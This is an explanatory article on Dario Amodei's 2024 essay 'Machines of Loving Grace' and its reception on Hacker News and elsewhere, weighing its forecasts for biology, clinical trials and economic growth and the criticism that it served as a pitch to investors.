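# The Hacker News reception of Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024)

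## Amodei's essay and its discussion on Hacker News

*Machines of Loving Grace* is an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on how much good very capable AI could do if nothing goes badly wrong. Amodei posted it on his website on 11 October 2024. The essay is about 14,000 words long and takes its title from a poem by Richard Brautigan. Among other things, Amodei forecasts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10. People argued over the essay on several forums, including Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator and read mostly by programmers and founders.

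Before working in AI, Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and did postdoctoral work at Stanford's medical school, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*. He later became vice president of research at OpenAI. In 2021 he and his sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice president for safety and policy, left to co-found Anthropic. By October 2024 Anthropic was selling access to its Claude language models in competition with OpenAI and Google, and Amazon had promised it up to $4 billion. It was also the large AI company that talked most about the dangers of AI. Amodei opens the essay by addressing this reputation, writing that people are wrong to take him for a "doomer".

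### What the essay assumes

Amodei's forecast rests on two assumptions. The first is that everything goes right, so the risks that he and Anthropic usually discuss have not come to pass. The second is that a certain kind of AI exists, and he considers only the 5 to 10 years after it arrives. He offers guesses, which he hopes are educated ones, and says more than once that they could easily be wrong.

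Amodei calls the AI he describes "powerful AI" because he finds the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), imprecise and loaded with science fiction associations. Powerful AI would probably resemble today's language models. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including typing, watching videos, ordering materials and telling laboratory staff which experiment to run. It would work independently on tasks that take days or weeks, asking questions when necessary, as a good employee would. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment.

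The definition also says that the computers used to train the model could then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. Models in 2024 already worked at about that speed, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps twenty. Amodei summarizes the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

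Much of the argument is already contained in that definition. One Nobel-level system would be a good colleague, but millions of them working at many times human speed would be an unprecedented research workforce. Complaints about the mistakes of 2024's chatbots are therefore relevant to whether and when powerful AI will arrive, but not to the claim about what would follow.

Amodei says little about timing. He writes that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. In January 2026 he published a sequel about the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that the blogger skybrian (2026) copied in *Dario Amodei — the adolescence of technology*, he writes that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", though it might be considerably further off. His earliest date had slipped by about a year in fifteen months. That counts against the 2026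 guess but not against the main forecast, which covers the period after powerful AI arrives.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

To estimate how much such a workforce would speed things up, Amodei borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to labour, land or capital is the extra output that one more unit brings when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much faster a given task would go with more intelligence and no other change, and then looking for what limits it.

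Amodei gives no formula, but the limit is easy to calculate. If a research project takes ten years, two of which are spent waiting for cells to grow and animals to age, infinitely fast thinking would cut it to two years. Greater intelligence could not improve on that fivefold speedup unless the waiting also got shorter. Programmers know this rule as Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it can be made faster.

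Amodei lists five things that might limit how much AI can speed up work. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and people take time to answer. Many experiments also have to happen in order because each builds on the last, so a project has a minimum length no matter how many copies of the AI work on it.

Amodei next discusses the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

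Some systems are inherently hard to predict, which Amodei calls intrinsic complexity. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity. In a chaotic system like this, a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially, so each tenfold reduction in that error extends reliable prediction by only the same fixed amount of time. Even enormous increases in computing power therefore let us predict only slightly further ahead.

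The fourth limit is constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical trial rules, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, though the technology works well. An AI that shared human values would not simply break the rules to get round such obstacles, and Amodei treats AI without those values as part of the discussion of risk. The fifth and last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, chips can hold only so many transistors before they become unreliable, and erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy.

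All of these limits except the physical laws can loosen. A clever enough researcher might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require a live animal, build the instrument that collects the missing data, or help redesign the clinical trial system. Amodei expects intelligence to be heavily bottlenecked at first and then to find more and more ways around the limits. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order, but his framework gives no way to answer it. Two people could accept all five limits, agree about every example, and still disagree tenfold about the speed of progress, because one expects the limits to give way within a few years and the other expects decades.

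### Between two extremes

Amodei uses the same framework to argue against two simpler views. The first, usually called the Singularity, is that AI will keep improving itself until, within days or even seconds, it has solved every scientific and engineering problem. Amodei agrees that AI will probably help build better AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and a smarter system would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments.

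The second view is that data and social obstacles already limit the pace of progress, so intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. Amodei takes this view seriously and notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised it as a worry, though he does not think either fully holds it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it.

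This reply is weaker than the one he gives to believers in the Singularity, where he can point to cells that divide at a fixed rate. At this stage of the essay, he supports it only with an intuition about what a crowd of clever people could do. The evidence comes later and is almost all about biology, so his case against the second extreme depends on how good that biological evidence is.

Amodei has since put more emphasis on the limits of what intelligence can do. In an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence" and doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some tasks than 100 million geniuses. The remark comes up in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI vastly smarter than humans. A footnote in Amodei's essay had already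 referred to "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence".

### The five subjects

Amodei applies the framework to biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. His confidence falls roughly in that order because, under the framework, the later subjects depend more on what people choose to do.

Amodei predicts what he calls the "compressed 21st century" in biology, in which medicine makes all the progress it would otherwise have made in the whole century within a few years of powerful AI. He extends the prediction to the brain, guessing that most mental illness can probably be cured. He also thinks mind uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but says it probably lies outside the 5 to 10 years he is writing about. The subheading of The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a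 utopia* (2024) drops this qualification, listing uploading your mind to the cloud as "an option too".

Amodei is "not as confident" about poverty, because economies involve many human constraints and corruption can defeat a good plan. He describes very fast growth in poor countries as a dream scenario that would require effort from everyone. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats too. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of advanced chips, slow its adversaries' access to them, and share the benefits of AI with countries that join its side.

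Amodei gives work the shortest treatment, which he attributes to a lack of clear answers. He thinks people will keep their jobs for a while by doing the parts that AI does badly, but that AI will eventually become so good and cheap that this stops working and society has to organise the economy differently. A universal basic income might be a small part of the new arrangement.

The essay is less uniformly optimistic than its reputation suggests. Amodei makes firm claims about biology, but critics of the chapter on democracy are attacking something he himself calls vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian".

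### How Hacker News works, and what survives of the discussion

Anyone with a Hacker News account can submit a link. Other users' votes each add a point, and the front page ranks submissions by points and age, so even a popular one usually sinks within a day or so. The comments under a link form its thread, with each reply below the comment it answers. Votes help to decide which comments appear near the top, but the site shows a comment's score only to the person who wrote it. Other readers can see that a comment ranked first but not how many people voted for it. Established users can also vote comments down, which makes them fade, and enough flags will hide a comment.

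A Hacker News thread is good evidence that programmers and founders found an argument worth making, but poor evidence of how many of them believed it. Most readers never comment, and those who do tend to have strong feelings or time to spare. Two stubborn people can fill half a page. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, and a vote may mean agreement or only that the remark was funny or well put.

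Searches did not find the essay's own Hacker News thread from October 2024, and *Hackernews posts about Dario Amodei*, an index of submissions, lists only a podcast about the essay. The thread's title, points, comment count and leading comments are therefore missing here. The Hacker News arguments in the later sections come from other threads, on AI in medicine and on Anthropic's money and warnings.

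One of those threads does refer to the essay directly. On 1 November 2024, the user mailyk commented that the submitted article, Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, was a response to Amodei. The article agrees that AI will accelerate biology, but argues that "first we must make it easier and faster to run experiments".

Hacker News readers were paying attention to Anthropic that month. On 22 October, eleven days after the essay appeared, the company announced a version of Claude that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, an ability Amodei included in his definition of powerful AI. The announcement received 1,454 points, by Plushcap's count, compared with 552 for the news of Amazon's investment a year earlier.

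MetaFilter, a general discussion site, also had a thread about the essay on 24 October, titled *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024). The title is a joke about the spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Amodei praises at the end of the essay. In *AI #86*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the reactions he had collected as "Much agreement, some notes of caution."

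Four views of the essay recur in these discussions. Its defenders read it as a careful forecast that states its assumptions and limits; EDRM praises predictions "grounded in science and analysis". Sceptics, many of them thinking of laboratories and clinical trials, answer that the forecasts ignore bottlenecks that no amount of intelligence can clear quickly. Others see the essay as a sales pitch, as The Verge did when its headline added that Amodei "just needs a few billion dollars first". Some people who share Anthropic's stated fears about AI object that the essay passes over the dangers the company was founded to address.

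## Disputes over the essay's forecasts for biology and economic growth

Sceptics with laboratory experience have objected most strongly to Amodei's claims about biology. His argument for forecasting a compressed 21st century has several steps, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

Amodei's forecast for biology starts from his view that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes in living cells, optogenetics, which makes neurons fire in response to light, and CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Since he thinks the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows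 from these discoveries, he concludes that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

A critic has to dispute the tenfold increase itself, because with that increase the forecast would hold even if the big discoveries drove exactly half of progress. If AI sped up that half tenfold and did nothing for the other half, overall progress would run at 5.5 times its normal speed. Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress, which is within Amodei's range.

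Amodei gives three reasons to expect it. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Finally, successful projects are often scrappy afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to matter more than money.

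CRISPR is the best evidence here, since an AI that had read the whole literature might have made the connection sooner. But we remember CRISPR because it worked, and nobody has counted the promising clues that sat in journals for 25 years and led nowhere. The other evidence is weaker. A scientist with one famous discovery gets better funding and students, which makes a second discovery more likely regardless of talent. Amodei also mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, whose work went without support for years. But the inventor already had the idea, and more people with good ideas would have faced the same funders.

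The forecast covers nearly all infectious disease, most genetic disease, Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Amodei says the list is not based on a rigorous method. For cancer, he notes that death rates have been falling about 2% a year and suggests that cuts of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, the rate would fall 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years.

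### Whether experiments set the pace

Niko McCarty, who wrote the Asimov Press response to the essay, thinks slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology because they limit how many ideas anyone can test. Almost every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. The price of synthetic DNA fell 200-fold after 2000 but stopped falling around 2020, and making a single human gene costs several hundred dollars.

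Thinking harder cannot yet replace these experiments, because biologists are bad at predicting their results. McCarty writes that nobody knows whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene until someone tries it. When scientists deleted the gene for an important protein called Akt1 from mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the others seemed entirely normal. Most methods of studying cells give only a snapshot of a few kinds of molecule, so even a much smarter biologist would be reasoning from the same limited data.

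Some Hacker News users had made a similar case before Amodei published. In a thread from the summer of 2024, *Wet-lab innovations will lead the AI revolution in biology*, the user lysozyme argued that AI would always advance more slowly in biology than in language, because people can judge text or a picture almost instantly, but checking whether a newly designed protein folds correctly "takes a week. Every time."

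Another commenter in that thread, jdeaton, had lost patience with biologists who promise that one clever experiment will collect a huge amount of data. These experiments chain together many steps, each with at best a 90% chance of success, and jdeaton thought the chance of getting any data soon falls to roughly zero. This is exaggerated, since at 90% per step an experiment would succeed about 35% of the time with ten steps, though only about one time in eight with twenty.

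The user throwawaymaths told a story that helps Amodei's case more than throwawaymaths intended. In this account, two postdoctoral researchers spent two years throwing away part of their sample because they misunderstood a routine method of separating molecules by size. About a month after throwawaymaths convinced them of the mistake, they looked at what they had been discarding and found their molecule assembling itself into cages, which led to important papers. Throwawaymaths thought machine learning would never speed up this sort of accident. Another user, staunton, replied that a good AI would have reviewed the experiment and caught the misconception. Staunton seems right, since the delay came from that misconception and not from slow-growing cells.

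Other delays are harder to eliminate through reasoning. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into the experiment. Rodriques says a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily residue that should not be there to catch the problem.

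How much AI can speed up a single project therefore depends on how much of its time goes on avoidable mistakes and how much on unavoidable waiting. Under Amdahl's law, a project that spends half its time waiting can at most double its speed, and a tenfold gain is possible only if waiting takes up a tenth of the time or less. In the laboratory work that McCarty and lysozyme describe, waiting takes up far more than a tenth of the time.

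Making one step faster may not help much either. McCarty suggests that even a 10% faster version of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, could speed up biology as a whole. In *PCR is a surprisingly near-optimal technology*, a Hacker News thread started by mailyk in April 2026, the user fabian2k wrote that preparation and handling take so long in a normal laboratory that the speed of the PCR itself hardly matters. A highly automated laboratory, fabian2k wrote, would gain more by running many reactions at once.

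### Running projects in parallel

Amodei also replies to the bottleneck argument that many of the big discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. For example, if 100 teams each need ten years to finish a project, they finish an average of ten projects a year. If AI halves the time per project and there are five times as many teams, they finish 100 a year, a tenfold increase even though each project goes only twice as fast.

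This also explains why, in the essay, Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though both would require at least a hundredfold speedup. A period of 5 to 10 years leaves time for experiments to finish and for researchers to learn from their failures, but a single year leaves very little.

However, a million copies of an AI working in parallel teams would need many more laboratories, and each extra project would use more enzymes, DNA, animals and equipment. In the 2024 thread, koeng complained that the price of a basic laboratory robot had risen from $2,500 in 2015 to about $10,000 and that enzymes had not become cheaper "in basically forever". The AI copies might design cheaper equipment, but someone would still have to build it.

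Paying for more laboratories doesn't remove the need to do some research steps in order. Suppose a cure requires a new measuring tool, then a discovery made with that tool, then a good animal model and finally a treatment. If each stage needs at least three years of experiments, the cure takes at least twelve years. Amodei's compressed 21st century therefore depends largely on how much unavoidable waiting the longest chains of this kind involve, because any result that requires more than ten years of it will miss his deadline. Biologists could make as many discoveries as they otherwise would in a century and still lack the ones that build on many others.

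Amodei bases his claim that most major discoveries are independent mainly on his experience as a biologist, and he gives no count. Some of his examples depend on each other. For instance, biologists noticed CRISPR while reading bacterial DNA, which required DNA sequencing.

Good simulations could shorten the chains. McCarty hopes to see a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments on real cells. Amodei likewise hopes that better simulations and animal models will reduce the number of attempts needed in human trials. But building a virtual cell requires many measurements that researchers have not yet made, so at first it adds a step to the chain.

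### Clinical trials

McCarty leaves aside clinical trials, which many sceptics see as the main obstacle. Amodei agrees that trials involve too much bureaucracy, but he blames much of their slowness on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to find out whether it is worth taking. Very effective treatments get through trials faster. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He expects a good drug to take about a year from start to finish.

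The statistics partly support him. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works five times as well needs about one twenty-fifth as many patients.

A smaller trial is not always much shorter, though. To show that a drug prevents a disease, researchers have to wait until enough people in the comparison group fall ill. This happened quickly with COVID because the virus was spreading fast. The HIV drug lenacapavir, one of McCarty's examples of recent progress, gave complete protection in its trial, but Gilead still enrolled 5,300 women. Alzheimer's develops over decades, and ageing over a lifetime. Amodei therefore wants a reliable biological marker of ageing, so that researchers can see early whether a treatment works. He admits in a footnote that we might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he forecasts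 and not yet know it.

Amodei has since repeated the one-year figure. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work, Amodei speculated that better drug design would make trials much faster and that they might take one year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo called this view common but flawed, arguing that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress today. According to the introduction to *AI After Drug Development*, an interview with Abhishaike Mahajan of the cancer start-up Noetik, finding drug candidates is not the bottleneck on new treatments.

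Patel's remark suggests a better argument for Amodei than the one Amodei made. If one in ten drugs now succeeds in trials and AI could raise that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments, even if no trial became shorter. Mahajan's point is much weaker against AI that can predict which drug candidates will work in people than against AI that only suggests more candidates, although learning to make those predictions would require a lot of data from people.

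### Growth of 20% a year

In Amodei's dream scenario, poor countries' economies would grow 20% a year, with 10 points coming from better economic decisions made with AI and 10 from the spread of new technology, including medicine. His precedent is the East Asian economies that sustained growth of about 10% a year in the late 20th century. An economy doubles in just over seven years at 10% annual growth and in under four at 20%.

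Amodei says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. He puts the region's income at about $2,000 per head, and the table shows what it would become at different growth rates.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, constant population | $3,200 | $5,200 |
| 20% growth, constant population | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% growth, population rising 2.5% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 |

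China's income per head in 2024 was about $13,000. If the population stayed the same, ten years of 20% growth would almost reach that level, but five years would get less than halfway. If the population grew by 2.5% a year, roughly the region's current rate, reaching it would take about twelve years.

Amodei is further off in the other half of the claim, that the same growth would raise much of the rest of the developing world above the current US level of about $75,000 per head. To pass that in ten years, a country would need about $12,100 per head today, even with no population growth. China meets that threshold, but India, at about $2,700, would reach only about $16,700. These figures may slightly underestimate income growth, because prices and currencies tend to rise as poor countries become richer, so incomes measured in dollars can grow faster than output. That effect would have to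 be enormous for India to pass the US level.

The two sources of growth also probably can't just be added together. The East Asian economies, the precedent for good policy, grew at 10% partly by adopting technology from richer countries, so that figure already includes some of the growth that Amodei counts separately. They also relied on exports, at first mostly factory goods made by low-paid workers. Amodei warns that automation could cause problems for countries that have not yet industrialised, and it might prevent them from growing through such exports at all.

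Faster growth also requires more investment. For example, if a country must invest four dollars in roads, power stations and machines to raise its annual output by one dollar, growing at 10% a year would take 40% of national income, which is very high but possible. Growing at 20% would take 80%, leaving people only 20% to live on. To grow that fast, the country would have to attract enormous sums from abroad, or AI would have to make each dollar of investment raise output by much more.

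Amodei discusses at length how corruption and weak institutions make all this harder. Governments would also have to want an AI's economic advice and follow it. He hopes that some technology will spread without their help, as mobile phones did in Africa. McCarty gives the less encouraging example of a rice that scientists developed to survive up to two weeks of flooding. When the seeds first reached South Asia, many farmers could not get them because others refused to trade with people of certain castes.

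Amodei writes that 20% growth is "not what happens by default", and that lagging countries will not fully catch up in the first few years. Consistent with this, Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* reports him later saying that AI could bring 10% growth to rich countries, with more catch-up growth possible in India. If US income per head grew 10% a year and sub-Saharan Africa's 20%, the average American would go from about 37 times as rich as the average African to about 16 times in ten years, but the gap in dollars would more than double.

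Many economists expect far less growth than this, even in rich countries. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. RAND simulated two economies, one in which autonomous AI can replace workers completely and one in which AI only assists them. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher with full autonomy, a figure RAND presents as an upper bound.

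Anthropic's own economists also treat very fast growth as an extreme case. The company's *What will our economic future look like?* sets out three scenarios for 2030. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work and the US economy grows at twice its normal rate. In the extreme one, AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, and growth reaches 15% a year, according to Mathrubhumi. The accompanying paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, places this scenario well beyond mainstream estimates, in which AI adds roughly 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even the extreme scenario's US growth rate is lower than the rate some of the world's poorest countries would reach in Amodei's dream scenario.

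### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Amodei's guess that powerful AI might arrive "as early as 2026" looks much more plausible than it did when he made it. AI systems have since proved long-unsolved theorems in mathematics and computer science, which is one of the abilities in his definition of powerful AI. These proofs are not evidence that AI has the other abilities he listed, such as directing laboratory work.

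Mathematics is also the subject in which bottlenecks matter least, because a mathematician does not have to wait for cells to grow and a computer can check a formal proof quickly. These results are therefore strong evidence that AI can supply the intelligence Amodei assumed, but they provide almost no evidence about how fast biology would then progress.

Laboratory automation has made some progress. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* describes a Boston laboratory where Ginkgo Bioworks' robots work on separate projects, each in its own glass case, supervised by human scientists. This could cut the handling time that fabian2k complained about and make it easier to run many experiments at once, but the cells still grow at their usual speed.

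The evidence from medicine is weaker, and enthusiasts have sometimes overstated it. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* examines a cancer vaccine that people on social media had credited to AI. The vaccine's first human trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release and after years of laboratory work. The article also anticipates the optimists' reply, that billions of superintelligent AIs with robot laboratories would do far better than today's models. Amodei's forecast is about AI of that kind, so the mistake of crediting AI with one vaccine does not refute it.

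It is also too early to test the growth forecast, so sub-Saharan Africa's growth of roughly 4% in 2025 does not count for or against Amodei. Even if powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026, the compressed 21st century would not be due until between 2031 and 2036. The first sign should come well before any cures, because new laboratory tools do not need clinical trials. If Amodei is right, biologists should begin to see an advance as important as CRISPR about ten times a year.

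## Disputes over Amodei's motives and Anthropic's warnings about risk

No one will be able to check Amodei's forecasts for years, so many readers judge them partly by who made them. He runs a company that needs enormous sums to train its models, and that money is easier to raise when people expect a lot from AI.

### The essay as a pitch to investors

Anthropic was reportedly seeking investment when Amodei published the essay. On 16 October 2024, five days after it appeared, The Verge called it "a pitch for investors" and noted reports that the company hoped to raise money at a valuation of $40 billion. Sherwood News gave a lower target, roughly double the company's valuation of about $15 billion.

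The Verge's argument also rested on competition among AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had published a similar essay, *The Intelligence Age*, shortly before OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. New rivals were also appearing, including a laboratory started by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The Verge argued that safety is a dull pitch, so even a company wary of hype had to make grand promises too. This would explain why Amodei, who had mostly discussed risks, wrote about the benefits that autumn.

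Hacker News users made the same accusation about his later writing. In the thread about Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on risks, the user firasd wondered what Amodei was seeing that firasd wasn't. strange_quark replied, "Billions of dollars." Another commenter there argued more carefully that Amodei need not be lying, but that advanced AI costs so much to build that he can't get the money to try unless people believe it will be wildly powerful. If that is right, Amodei could be sincere and still be a poor judge, since people readily believe what their work depends on.

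Amodei also had defenders. Lerc complained in the same thread that people dismiss any talk of a desirable future as idealism or hype, and asked how we can choose a course "if we can't talk about where we want to end up". In June 2026, under a post by Amodei on AI policy, TobyTheCamel accepted that the head of a company about to sell shares has an incentive to talk up its technology, but thought it "awfully binary" to ignore everything he says for that reason.

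Amodei saw the accusation coming. He begins the 2024 essay with four reasons why he and Anthropic seldom discuss the benefits of AI:

- Market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions can greatly change the risks, so talking about risks achieves more.
- AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists, and he thinks it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a financial expression for promoting a view because you profit if others believe it.
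- He dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.
- Science fiction trappings, such as uploaded minds and space travel, make people take the subject less seriously.

These reasons explain Anthropic's earlier silence better than they explain the essay. If most of the benefits will arrive by themselves, describing them changes little. Amodei answers that fear alone doesn't motivate people enough and "we need hope as well". That is a respectable reason to write, but admitting that an essay might look like propaganda doesn't show that it isn't propaganda, since a skilled salesman would admit the same thing.

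Amodei's financial interest is a reason to check what he says, and some of the essay, such as the history of CRISPR, is easy to check. His interest matters more where he asks readers to rely on his judgement, as with his claim that many of the big discoveries in biology are independent. A reader who suspects a sales pitch has reason to give those passages less weight, but not the rest of the essay.

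The timing is only weak evidence that the essay was a pitch to investors, because AI companies raise money so often. If Anthropic spends half its time fundraising, an essay written without investors in mind has an even chance of coming out during a fundraising round, while one written as a pitch is almost certain to. The timing is therefore at most twice as likely if the essay was a pitch, so someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should put the chance of a pitch at no more than two in three. Half is a guess, but a plausible one, since Amazon invested another $4 billion in November 2024 and Anthropic completed further rounds in March and September 2025.

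Much stronger evidence would be messages showing when Amodei began writing and whether anyone involved in the fundraising asked him to, or a comparison with what Anthropic was telling investors in private. In a 2023 pitch deck that is now public, the company wrote that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Amodei makes no such claim for Anthropic in the essay. He says the benefits will come largely from market forces, and a reader who found him convincing might just as well have invested in Google. This is evidence against The Verge's reading, though not decisive, because optimism about AI in general helps every company raising money for it.

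There is also some evidence that Amodei's interest in the benefits of AI is sincere. Kantrowitz's *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei's father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Together with Amodei's doctorate in biophysics, this suggests that he cared about faster medical progress well before he had to raise money for a company, though it doesn't explain why he published the essay in October 2024.

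### A cautious company describing a near-utopia

The Verge also thought the essay was out of step with Anthropic's reputation for sober assessment of risk. It found only one mention of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, and none of safety. But those counts don't reflect the start of the essay, where Amodei says he concentrates on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future.

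Predicting large benefits from AI is consistent with warning about its dangers, because a person who expects AI to be extremely powerful has reason to expect both. An engineer can likewise promise that a dam will supply a city with electricity and warn that it could flood a city if it failed. An AI that could cure most diseases would probably also be powerful enough to do serious harm.

Amodei describes the good outcome in detail but doesn't say how likely he thinks it is, which is a large omission for the head of a company building powerful AI. A reader can agree with him about the benefits and the dangers and still not know whether building it is a good bet.

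### The assumption that people stay in control

People who worry about AI escaping human control had a different complaint, mostly made outside Hacker News. In his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay "mostly good" but objected that Amodei assumes, without explaining how, that the AIs are aligned and people remain in charge. Amodei then moves on to whether democracies or autocracies will benefit. Mowshowitz described the result as "something between burying the lede and a category error".

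Amodei can reply that his forecast is openly conditional, and such forecasts are legitimate. A finance ministry, for example, can estimate how much a tax would raise without predicting whether parliament will pass it.

This reply doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection, because how people keep control of the AI would affect everything else in the forecast. He noticed that the more concrete Amodei becomes, the more he seems to describe a world of "AI as mere tool", even though the same AI is supposed to amount to a country of geniuses. If people could control it only by slowing it down or checking each of its decisions, it would do much less of the work that Amodei's medical forecasts rely on.

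The assumption matters even more to his advice on foreign policy. His plan to give democracies a lead by controlling the supply of chips makes sense if the winner of the race can control the AI it has built. If learning to control it takes years of extra work, a race could leave too little time for that work, and which side wins would matter much less. A lead could also give democracies time for the work, but they would have to be willing to use it that way.

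A commenter on LessWrong argued that the essay assumes someone has found an alignment method so cheap that practically every developer adopts it. The commenter's charitable explanation for the omission was that a piece for the general public can't carry much nuance, partly because hostile readers will exploit it. That may well be Amodei's reason, but it would not make the assumption any safer to base policy on.

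### Warnings as advertising

Other critics distrust Anthropic's warnings as much as its promises. A company that warns its product might be dangerous also implies that the product is powerful. A commenter in the January 2026 thread described Anthropic's strategy as exaggerating the harm language models can do and then presenting itself as the safest supplier.

Anthropic's caution does seem to attract customers. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that the company's stance was helping it win over big business when it was worth $183 billion. A bank, for example, has obvious reasons to prefer an AI supplier that is careful about risks. But this doesn't show that Anthropic adopted the stance for profit. Amodei told Kahn that when Anthropic started, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," though he would be unlikely to say otherwise.

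A harsher version of the charge is that Anthropic wants regulations that hurt its competitors. Critics call this regulatory capture, a term that originally meant a regulator coming to serve the industry it was supposed to supervise. A month after the essay, Fortune (2024) reported that Amodei supported some regulation of AI and that Anthropic had backed a controversial California bill, which the governor vetoed. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued that restricting AI means restricting mathematics. Amodei replied that the whole universe is mathematics, including the brain, so calling something mathematics doesn't help determine whether it is safe.

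The accusation grew much louder in June 2026, when Amodei proposed letting the government block AI models it considers too risky. According to The New Republic, Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and approaching a valuation of $1 trillion. The magazine mocked his claims about both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and said sarcastically that he luckily had a plan to stop the products making him rich from wiping everyone out.

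In the Hacker News thread on the proposal, simplyluke wrote that Amodei had been "beating the regulatory capture drum" for years. Tptacek thought it "normal, expected, and healthy" for companies to propose rules for their own industry. Ofjcihen answered that this ignored how obviously the proposal would benefit Anthropic.

The critics' best argument came from kouteiheika, who pointed to a proposed requirement that developers of advanced models keep their weights secure. Weights are the numbers in a trained model, and some of Anthropic's competitors publish theirs so that anyone can run the model. A developer can't publish weights and also keep them secure, so kouteiheika took the proposal to mean "make open-weight models illegal". If the rule applied to all advanced models, it would protect Anthropic from cheap competition whatever Amodei's motives were. However, nobody can recall weights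 once they are published, so someone who sincerely feared misuse would ask for the same rule.

A critic can consistently call both the promises and the warnings advertising, because they may have different audiences. Promises appeal to investors, warnings appeal to careful customers and regulators, and both make the product sound powerful. The explanation's weakness is that it fits almost anything Amodei might write. In 2024 critics attributed a hopeful essay to fundraising, and in 2026 they attributed a warning to an upcoming share sale. Someone could have attributed silence to strategy too. To be taken seriously, critics need to name something that Anthropic would not do if it were only advertising.

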